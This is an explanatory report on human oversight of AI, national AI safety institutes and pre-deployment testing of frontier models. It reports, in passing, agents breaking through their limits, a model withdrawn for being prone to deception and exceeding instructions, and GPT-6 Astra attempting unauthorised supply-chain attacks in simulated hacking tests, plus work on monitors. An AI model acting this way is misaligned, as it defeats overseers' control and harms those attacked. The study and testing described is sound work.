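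Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any conditions in which participants found out the right answers. When participants saw explanations of the AI's output but never learned the right answers, the human–AI combination did 0.31 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When they got both explanations and the right answers, the combination did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty around this estimate includes no gain. No experiment varied feedback on purpose, so something else may explain the difference. Experience alone is probably not enough, since people in the experiment that The Parliament Magazine describes did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds.

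Like employers, lenders rarely see how the people they rejected would have done, so loan officers get feedback only on their mistaken approvals.

A more promising method is to have people and AI judge separately and then combine their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI alone because doctors and AI made different errors. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may lose this advantage. Green cites evidence that people use an algorithm better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice.

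### A reviewer who adds mistakes

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects 40% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overturns 4% of the 950 right ones. That removes 20 errors and adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 68. The reviewer looks competent, having left 96% of the right decisions alone, but adds errors overall because right decisions outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

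Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Review reduces errors only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e. In the example, c/w is 10, but it would need to be above 19. The table shows what would happen if one thing changed.

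| Change | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| The reviewer corrects 80% of errors | 50 | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| The reviewer overturns only 2% of right decisions | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| The software is worse, with 150 errors | 150 | 60 | 34 | 124 |
| The reviewer sees only 190 doubtful cases, which contain 40 of the errors | 50 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

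Doubling the share of errors the reviewer catches barely helps, but the same imperfect reviewer does much better when given only a well-chosen fifth of the cases. Software that estimates its own uncertainty could select those cases. A right of appeal also directs attention to doubtful cases, but Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to use it. Review becomes harder to justify as software improves. If the software's error rate is 1%, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one for review to prevent more errors than it causes.

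Counting all errors equally can be misleading. If the 20 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 38 new ones were unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would want the reviewer. A law that requires oversight therefore needs to specify which mistakes it is meant to prevent.

### Agents that act too fast to approve

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. If an agent took 5,000 actions in an hour, a person would need nearly seven hours to approve them all at five seconds each. Individual actions can also look harmless when the plan as a whole is harmful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the usual models of oversight assume that software gives one output to a person who is waiting for it.

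Checking an agent's finished work is difficult too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A company that asks its staff whether they checked the work, or counts how often they did, could easily mistake poor oversight for good oversight. The study was small, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual.

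People can oversee an agent's goals and permissions instead of approving each action. A shop could let an agent pay refunds of up to €100, require a person's approval above that, and give it no access to customers' bank details. Staff would set a daily limit on total refunds, check a sample of them, and be able to cut off the agent's access. They would have time to think about a few decisions rather than rushing through thousands. They would also need to understand less about the agent. Rost argues that as AI becomes more capable than its overseers, following its reasoning becomes harder for them than intervening from outside.

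Staff may widen an agent's permissions to save time, and many small permitted actions can add up to a large harm. The limits must also stop an agent that tries to get around them, as the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed. Monitoring has failed in some cases, and Article 14's stop button is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. The button also cannot recall a payment or a message.

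### How far governments agree on oversight

Governments agree on the wording of human oversight and, roughly, on its core definition, that a person can intervene in what a system does. They have not agreed on when someone must be able to intervene, or what that person needs in order to do it well. Article 14 of the EU AI Act settles part of this for the EU but does not yet apply.

The EU's data protection law restricts important decisions made solely by machine, and this rule has spread widely. Green found laws or proposals modelled on it in Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Mauritius and Uganda, among others. Some prohibit such decisions by default, while others only give people safeguards, such as a human review afterwards. The rule is the easiest oversight rule to satisfy on paper, because an employer can add a person who approves whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities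 have said that such token involvement does not count, but they still have to prove in each case that the involvement was token.

There is no common way to check compliance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, but most of the EU's technical standards are still in development. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which might justify testing the overseers, but it names no test and no minimum share of errors they must catch. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a system has an override button, but to find out whether loan officers use it well, the inspector would have to add applications with known errors to their normal work and count both the errors they caught and the good decisions they wrongly overrode.

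## What a national AI safety institution is and what makes it independent

Testing whether loan officers catch an AI system's mistakes requires people who understand the software, and few governments employed many such people before 2023. National AI safety institutions now employ some, but most of these institutions focus on frontier models and leave other authorities to oversee how banks and employers use AI.

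Most of these state-backed bodies do five kinds of work:

- They evaluate models. In July 2026, for example, the British and American institutions tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack computer networks.
- They do research, such as the British institute's experiments on how chatbots persuade people.
- They write technical guidance. Japan AISI, the Japanese institution, has published a guide to AI incidents that treats them as inevitable and concentrates on noticing and containing them.
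- They advise their own government. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.
- They exchange methods and results with their counterparts abroad.

### How it differs from a regulator or an auditor

Suppose a new model gives useful help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. Several kinds of organizations might find out, but they could do very different things about it.

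| Body | Who it answers to | What it can do about the model |
|---|---|---|
| National AI safety institution | Usually a minister | Test the model and report the danger |
| Regulator | The law and the courts | Order changes, impose fines or stop sales |
| Standards body | Its members or the government | Write down how to test such models |
| Company's safety team | The company's managers | Change the model, or advise against releasing it |
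| Private auditor | Usually the client who pays | Report the danger to the client |

To hold a company to account, someone must be able to see what it does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences, according to a test that Rost borrows from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can do all three for medical devices. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, and it can recall a device, require a new label or withdraw permission to sell it. Most AI safety institutions can only see what a developer does, and only if the developer lets them.

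Testers without legal power can still get a model changed, because developers have their own reasons to fix dangerous faults. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both list vulnerabilities the British institute found in their recent models, and that they list none from the US centre. The companies chose which findings to credit, but the lists are some evidence that the British testers find problems the companies' own staff miss.

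The categories overlap in practice. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body. The EU's AI Office evaluates models and enforces the law on them, so it is both a safety institution and a regulator.

### From a proposal to a dozen institutions

Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an influential early case for state testing in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that AI was changing faster than governments could make rules for it, so governments should invest in measuring what AI systems can do and what effects they have. With regular measurements, officials could notice a dangerous new capability early and see when a system already in use was harming people.

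NIST had been doing something similar with face recognition for years. In 2019 it published tests of 189 algorithms, many of which wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. NIST could not ban any of them, but its results gave legislators and buyers evidence that the makers had not supplied. A government laboratory can, if asked, test for fairness without having regulatory power.

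The institutions that Britain and the United States founded in 2023 mostly took up the part of the proposal on dangerous capabilities. The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. By then Japan and Singapore had institutions too, and others soon followed. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in 10 countries besides Britain, often set up with British help. Any such count depends on whether it includes bodies like the EU's regulator or China's association of research institutes.

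The table compares eleven of these institutions. In the rows from Japan down, the funding and staff figures are the ones governments gave when they set up the institution or its host, so current figures may differ.

| Institution | Host | Legal basis | Money and staff | Remit | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute, 2023 | Science ministry | No statute | About $80–90 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Severe risks from advanced AI, especially to security | None |
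| US: CAISSI, 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | No statute | $10 million a year, plus a loan; under a third of the British staff | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models; voluntary standards | None |
| EU: AI Office, 2024 | European Commission | AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Enforcing the rules on general-purpose models | Can demand access, impose fines and order a recall |
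| Japan: AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No statute | Funded through its host | Guidance and evaluation methods, including for fairness | None |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | No statute | S$50 million for its host centre | Research on testing and safe use | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute, 2024 | State electronics research institute | AI Basic Act | About 30 staff planned | Evaluation, research and policy advice | None; the science ministry enforces the act |
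| Canada: AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Innovation ministry | No statute | C$50 million over five years | Research on risks from advanced AI | None |
| France: INESIA, 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | No statute | Staff of existing public bodies | Evaluation, security and support for regulators | None |
| India: AI Safety Institute, 2025 | IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | No statute | A share of the mission's funds | Safety in Indian conditions, including bias | None |
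| China: AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | Network of universities, laboratories and state research institutes | No statute | Staff of its members | Research and international contact | None; other agencies regulate AI |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute, announced 2025 | Industry department | No statute | A$29.9 million | Testing and advice to regulators | None |

Only the EU's office has power of its own over developers. In South Korea, legislation protects the institute's existence but leaves enforcement to the ministry. In China, the Cyberspace Administration already runs compulsory security assessments for developers, so the association adds little to the state's control over them. It is mainly useful as a point of contact for foreign institutions.

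The institutions' remits also differ on the shared principles. A 2024 guide from Japan's institute lists fairness and transparency among the things evaluators should consider. India's programme has funded work on reducing bias and explaining AI decisions. Both countries have fewer frontier developers than the United States, so their officials probably have more reason to worry about how imported models treat local people and languages. The British and American institutions, which have the longest record of testing frontier models, give fairness the least attention.

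### Why Britain replaced "safety" with "security"

Britain's institute originally had a broader remit. Its early plans included a team on AI's effects on society, and in February 2024 it gave racially biased pictures from image generators as an example of the harms that concerned it. A year later Peter Kyle, then the science minister, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would focus on the use of AI in weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry.

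Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. This was nearly true, because bias had never been a large part of its testing. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, how well models act as agents, and how easily users could get around their safeguards. Fairness had the clearest place of the three shared principles in the institute's original remit, but the government removed it before the institute had done much work on it.

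The distinction between safety and security is clearer in research than in politics. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system. A medical system that resists every hacker but misdiagnoses women because of biased data is secure but unsafe. Under these definitions, bias and a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend are both safety problems.

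Much of the British institute's work is still safety research in this sense. The AI Security Institute lists alignment (making models pursue the aims people intend) and control (limiting the damage if they do not) among its subjects. "Security" in its new name means something closer to national security. The name change therefore mattered less for research on dangerous models than for research on unfair ones.

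There is a reasonable case for leaving bias out. Testers who see only the model would miss any bias from a recruitment tool's data and settings. Experts on viruses and hacking may also know little about discrimination. Britain's equality commission and data protection authority can both investigate an employer or a bank.

The main weakness of this case is that some bias comes from the model. If a model rates the same CV lower when it has a woman's name on it, every recruitment tool built on that model may inherit the fault. One test before release could find the fault for all of them. Equality authorities mostly deal with organisations that already use AI, so they would have to find it one employer at a time.

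The renaming came three days after JD Vance's speech against excessive regulation at the Paris summit. Critics suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington. Whatever the motive, the government changed the institute's remit with an announcement and did not need a vote in Parliament.

### What independence would require

An evaluation is useful to the public only if the testers can report a result that somebody powerful dislikes. A national institution needs four kinds of independence to do that.

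1. Independence from developers means that the institution can examine a model and report on it without needing the company's goodwill.
2. Independence from ministers means that politicians cannot alter a finding, or dismiss the head of the institution because of one.
3. Independence in money and staff means that the institution has secure funds and enough experts to choose its own tests and carry them out.
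4. The right to publish means that the institution decides what to release, with narrow exceptions for secrets that would help an attacker.

An institution can have one kind of independence without the others. Britain's institute is well funded and publishes often, but it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how fragile its access proved in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from Britain until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute had done nothing to offend the developers, but it lost access for 17 days.

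AI companies may also influence an institution through its staff. The AI Security Institute advertises that its team includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The US centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. People who have built frontier models know where to look for faults, and governments could hardly test the models without some of them. But they may also have friends at the companies they test, or hope to return there. Banking regulators have the same problem and commonly manage it with rules on shareholdings, conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs. Such rules are easier to enforce in an institution large enough to assign a test to someone else when a staff member has a conflict.

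### The US centre's changing task

The US centre has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which shifted the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change followed a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

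The centre's task changed along with its name in 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would now concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would assess foreign models for hidden faults and foreign influence. It would act as the AI industry's main contact in the government, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

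The centre therefore both tests American models and helps to promote them. In March 2026, its chief of staff presented five areas of focus: the adoption of AI across the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Finding that a leading American model was dangerous would help with secure deployment but could harm exports.

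The United States faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics argued that the commission usually put promotion first, and Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. The US centre does not regulate, so the parallel is incomplete, but its testers have a similar reason to avoid bad news. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy or State, partly because the Department of Commerce exists to encourage economic growth.

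### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Transformer reports that the White House intervened to remove Burns, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government over military uses of its models. Burns had no time to produce a test result that anyone could object to, so the removal was not a punishment for one, but it showed future directors how easily they could lose the job.

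The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Most accounts call this a resignation. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democrat Ro Khanna also calls it a resignation in one passage, but says in another that the White House forced Fall out (Khanna, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

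A statute could make such removals harder by giving the director a fixed term and listing the grounds for dismissal. The centre has no statute, so the administration could also abolish it without asking Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives' science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law. Transformer expects the bill mainly to let the centre do its present work with more stability. The bill would also commission a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and gain new powers.

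The law doesn't protect Britain's institute much better. It is a directorate of the science ministry, and its staff are civil servants who answer to a minister. Ministers have so far funded it and let it publish, but a future minister could cut its funding and restrict its publishing without a new law.

### Ten million dollars a year

The US centre receives $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funds at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much. These comparisons imply similar British budgets, of about $80 million and just under $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff, although nearly all the American frontier developers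 have much closer legal and political ties to Washington than to London.

A small budget limits a centre's independence because it limits what the centre can choose to test. Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and specialists who could earn far more at AI companies. A centre that can afford only a few thorough evaluations a year must take on what its ministers consider urgent, and will have little left for problems they would prefer to ignore. It also depends more on free access to models and on what companies tell it about their own tests. A third of the centre's money for 2026 is a loan, which makes long-term hiring harder to plan.

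The centre may get more money. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year, the most the committee's rules allowed. An earlier draft of a larger AI bill proposed $100 million, more than the British institute receives. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that asks the government to test it more thoroughly may sincerely want better testing, but it may also want to deal with a federal body that has no power to punish it instead of a state regulator that does.

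### What the centre may publish

On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The centre would continue testing for the government's own use. Officials were increasingly worried that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

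Security justifies some secrecy here, as it does for companies' own reports, but the public can learn that a model failed a test without being told how to repeat the attack. According to a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd (Budd, 2026), the executive order tells the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and lets the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, because outside researchers build on its findings.

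Five months later ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is too broad. NIST lists several publications by the centre since the June instruction:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which NIST (2026) released on 17 July;
- the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, released on 23 July;
- work on a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August;
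- recommended practices for dealing with incidents during the training and testing of AI;
- draft guidance on measuring how much AI increases what people can do, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

The centre still publishes about Chinese models and testing methods, but the list includes no assessment of a named American model. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack, on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. The assessment does not name those models or the companies that make them. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes published a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

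This silence probably began before the June instruction, since every model named on NIST's list since the 2025 renaming has been Chinese. The instruction may therefore have stopped few forthcoming reports, although nobody outside the government can know what the centre would have released. The pattern suits an administration that wants buyers to distrust Chinese AI and trust American AI, and it leaves Americans with the least information about the models they use most.

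Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to check whether these models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna complains that the centre's latest evaluations no longer include such findings. The centre's records have also shrunk. According to Transformer, the Department of Commerce removed a web page in May about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. The White House later declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September that followed a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

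### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November ABC News cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

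Critics fear political interference. The president's advisers have promised the AI industry light regulation and want American companies to beat Chinese ones, so they have reasons to soften or hide a bad result. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because it may leave no written order for Congress or a court to examine. One of the two men in charge had also helped stop the centre's public reports.

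Others argue that the centre needs to be closer to power, since it had little influence at a distance. In 2026 the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Transformer reports that the centre was only marginally involved in either decision. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the restriction, but presidential advisers and business leaders decided the outcome. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Department of Commerce was the reason for the move. Officials working beside the president's advisers might at least get them to read the test results, and might obtain more money.

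The British case partly supports the second view. Britain's institute has close links to the prime minister's office and the intelligence services, and Transformer considers it more influential within government than the US centre. But the British institute kept publishing named results as it gained influence. The US centre has moved closer to the White House while publishing fewer findings, and it has no permanent director or statute, so outsiders have little way to tell whether its advice has changed.

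Both readings could prove right, because the centre's staff may have more influence over the president's decisions but less freedom to tell the public what they found. Evidence for the hopeful reading would include a larger budget, a permanent director with technical experience, and a published report that embarrassed an American company. None of these had appeared by early November.

### Public testers or private ones

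The American experience strengthens the case for giving some of the work to private evaluators, whom a president cannot dismiss. Several independent evaluators would also be harder to silence than one public centre. Private evaluators can pay more than the civil service and expand faster. Britain's assurance industry, which includes testing firms and advisers on AI risk, already accounts for 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

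Private evaluators have a different weakness because the companies they test often pay them. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. Paid audits can become poor when nobody checks them closely. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, at least one auditor tested a tool on randomly generated scores. Some tests also require secrets that governments will not share widely, such as what knowledge a terrorist would still need to build a weapon. A public institution can test a model for such dangers without a paying client and keep testing when no company wants the results.

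Many proposals combine the two. The larger American AI bill would have the US centre license and supervise private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one, but would not have to follow its recommendations. For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, could become the common tool. Several other national institutes already use it.

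The value of such a scheme would depend on who chooses the auditor and who checks the work. If a developer chose its own auditor from a long list, it would still have some power over the result. If the public institution assigned auditors and repeated a sample of their tests, an auditor would have more to lose from a careless audit than from one the developer disliked. The institution would still need its own skilled staff to recognise a bad test.

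An institute that supervises auditors could also face a new conflict of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help domestic assurance firms grow and win contracts, which would require ministers to widen its remit. The institute would then have a reason to overlook a weak British auditor, much as the US centre has a reason to be lenient with American developers. One solution would be for another part of government to promote the industry.

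## What a check before deployment consists of

A pre-deployment check is an evaluation of a model by someone other than its developer before the public can use it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra went through at least two in the autumn of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well it could hack, and SecureBio, a private organisation that works on biological risks, tested whether it could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of its tests, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the dates of AISI's.

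| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions, close to the final product |
| 10–13 November | AISI runs its hacking test |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 1–2 December | AISI and SecureBio publish their results |

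### From access to release

A check starts with an agreement on access, which the developer is free to refuse in most countries. The agreement has to settle which version the testers will receive, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. Some had the full safeguards that customers would encounter, while another, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards. Testers need both kinds to learn what an ordinary user could get from the model and what someone could get by defeating its safeguards.

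The testers then choose which harms to look for, because they cannot test everything in a few weeks. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institution INESIA advises testers to establish first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. Most checks on frontier models concentrate on a few severe harms. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

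Before testers can trust a low score, they have to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. They give the model suitable tools, reword their instructions and let it work for longer. In April 2026 AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was still making progress when it reached that limit, so a lower limit would have led AISI to underestimate it.

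The capability tests range from questions with known answers to long simulations. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. But these exercises test one skill at a time. The Last Ones, a longer simulation, has 32 steps and would take a person 20 hours, AISI estimates. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Counting steps lets testers see progress before any model finishes the whole simulation. A test can no longer measure improvement once a model has a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, has one on the public hacking benchmark ExploitBench, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source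 Maintainers in Testing*.

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a protected model help with something dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra has two layers of protection against biological misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen what passes through it. SecureBio found that with the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. This is good evidence that a check can improve a model before release, although the versions with both layers had always refused these requests. Testers report early so that developers have time to respond. SecureBio sent its first findings after four days, which left OpenAI more than two weeks to act on them.

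The developer usually makes the release decision, even when a government institution has done the testing. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own tests showed that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit for this but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI accepted some disadvantage by giving up an early release, but a competitor with the same test results could have gone ahead.

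### Measuring a capability and judging a model safe

Suppose testers find that a model can complete 60% of a simulated attack. They have measured a capability, but they cannot call the model safe or unsafe without a threshold, a level of danger at which the developer must add protections or hold the model back. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model can reach in either of two ways:

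- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise a new attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI wrote this threshold and can change it, and reaching it does not stop a release. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says the company responded with stronger protections against harmful hacking and stricter isolation of the model during development. GPT-6.2 Astra is also at that level, and both models are on the market.

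Few laws set a threshold for what a model may be able to do when it goes on sale. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act do not, though both use the computing power used to train a model to help determine which developers have duties. The EU's AI Office can restrict a dangerous model, but it would have to judge the danger case by case.

A safety case is one way to get from measurements to a judgement. AISI defines it as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The simplest safety case is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. A developer whose model has passed a demanding hacking test can no longer argue this. It has to show that its safeguards, monitoring and limits on access would stop an attacker, which is harder to prove because attackers will look for whatever the developer overlooked.

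### Two models and the Zero Energy network

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report AISI published on 1 December 2026, describes its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack without human help. It imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges had left a weak route for models to find. According to the report, Zero Energy has stronger security and no such route, so a model had to discover a weakness that nobody had planted.

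| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost to succeed | $168 | $429 | – |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a technical fault unrelated to the models ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

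Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The models ran without their cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences but no staff watching for intruders, so the test gives no evidence on whether a model could avoid detection. A setup error by AISI also gave the models too much access to internal systems, so they started like an attacker who already had a foothold, though without login details. Other conditions are harder to weigh. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', which meant fewer weaknesses to find but also less to search.

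The setup error weakens the evidence that these models can break into a network from outside. It does not explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt on the same range. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. In the next version of the range, AISI will separately test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold.

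The test took five hours to run, but AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected it to remain difficult for much longer. A model had first completed the easier range, The Last Ones, only in April. Some press coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months, which is misleading because, as Thesis9 points out, those months were not spent attacking the range.

AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the model went on sale and published its results two weeks afterwards. It may have tested GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI released that model in September, because it had paused its riskiest hacking tests from August until the end of September. The report is evidence of what the models can do without their safeguards, and it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both, but it does not measure what a customer could do with the public version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2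 Astra with tighter limits on hacking help and offers a more permissive version only to approved security specialists.

### Which of the shared principles a check covers

The subjects of these checks have changed little since the British and American institutions ran their first joint tests. AISI published the joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and the joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 a month later. The Claude test covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Both reports also appeared after the models had gone on sale. The table compares the main kinds of test, including some of AISI's wider research, with the principles of fairness, transparency and human oversight.

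| What testers examine | Closest of the three principles | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons | None | How the model treats ordinary users |
| Safeguards against misuse | None | Whether refusals fall unequally on different groups |
| Actions that nobody authorised, and the monitors meant to catch them | Human oversight, in part | Whether people who use the model's output can correct it |
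| Whether a model admits to being AI | Transparency, in part | Reasons for decisions about individuals |

Human oversight gets the most attention of the three principles. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would go beyond its instructions during a hacking evaluation. A second AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on.) AISI has also tested the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. This research concerns whether a developer can keep control of its model, which is a separate matter from whether a loan officer can overrule a credit score.

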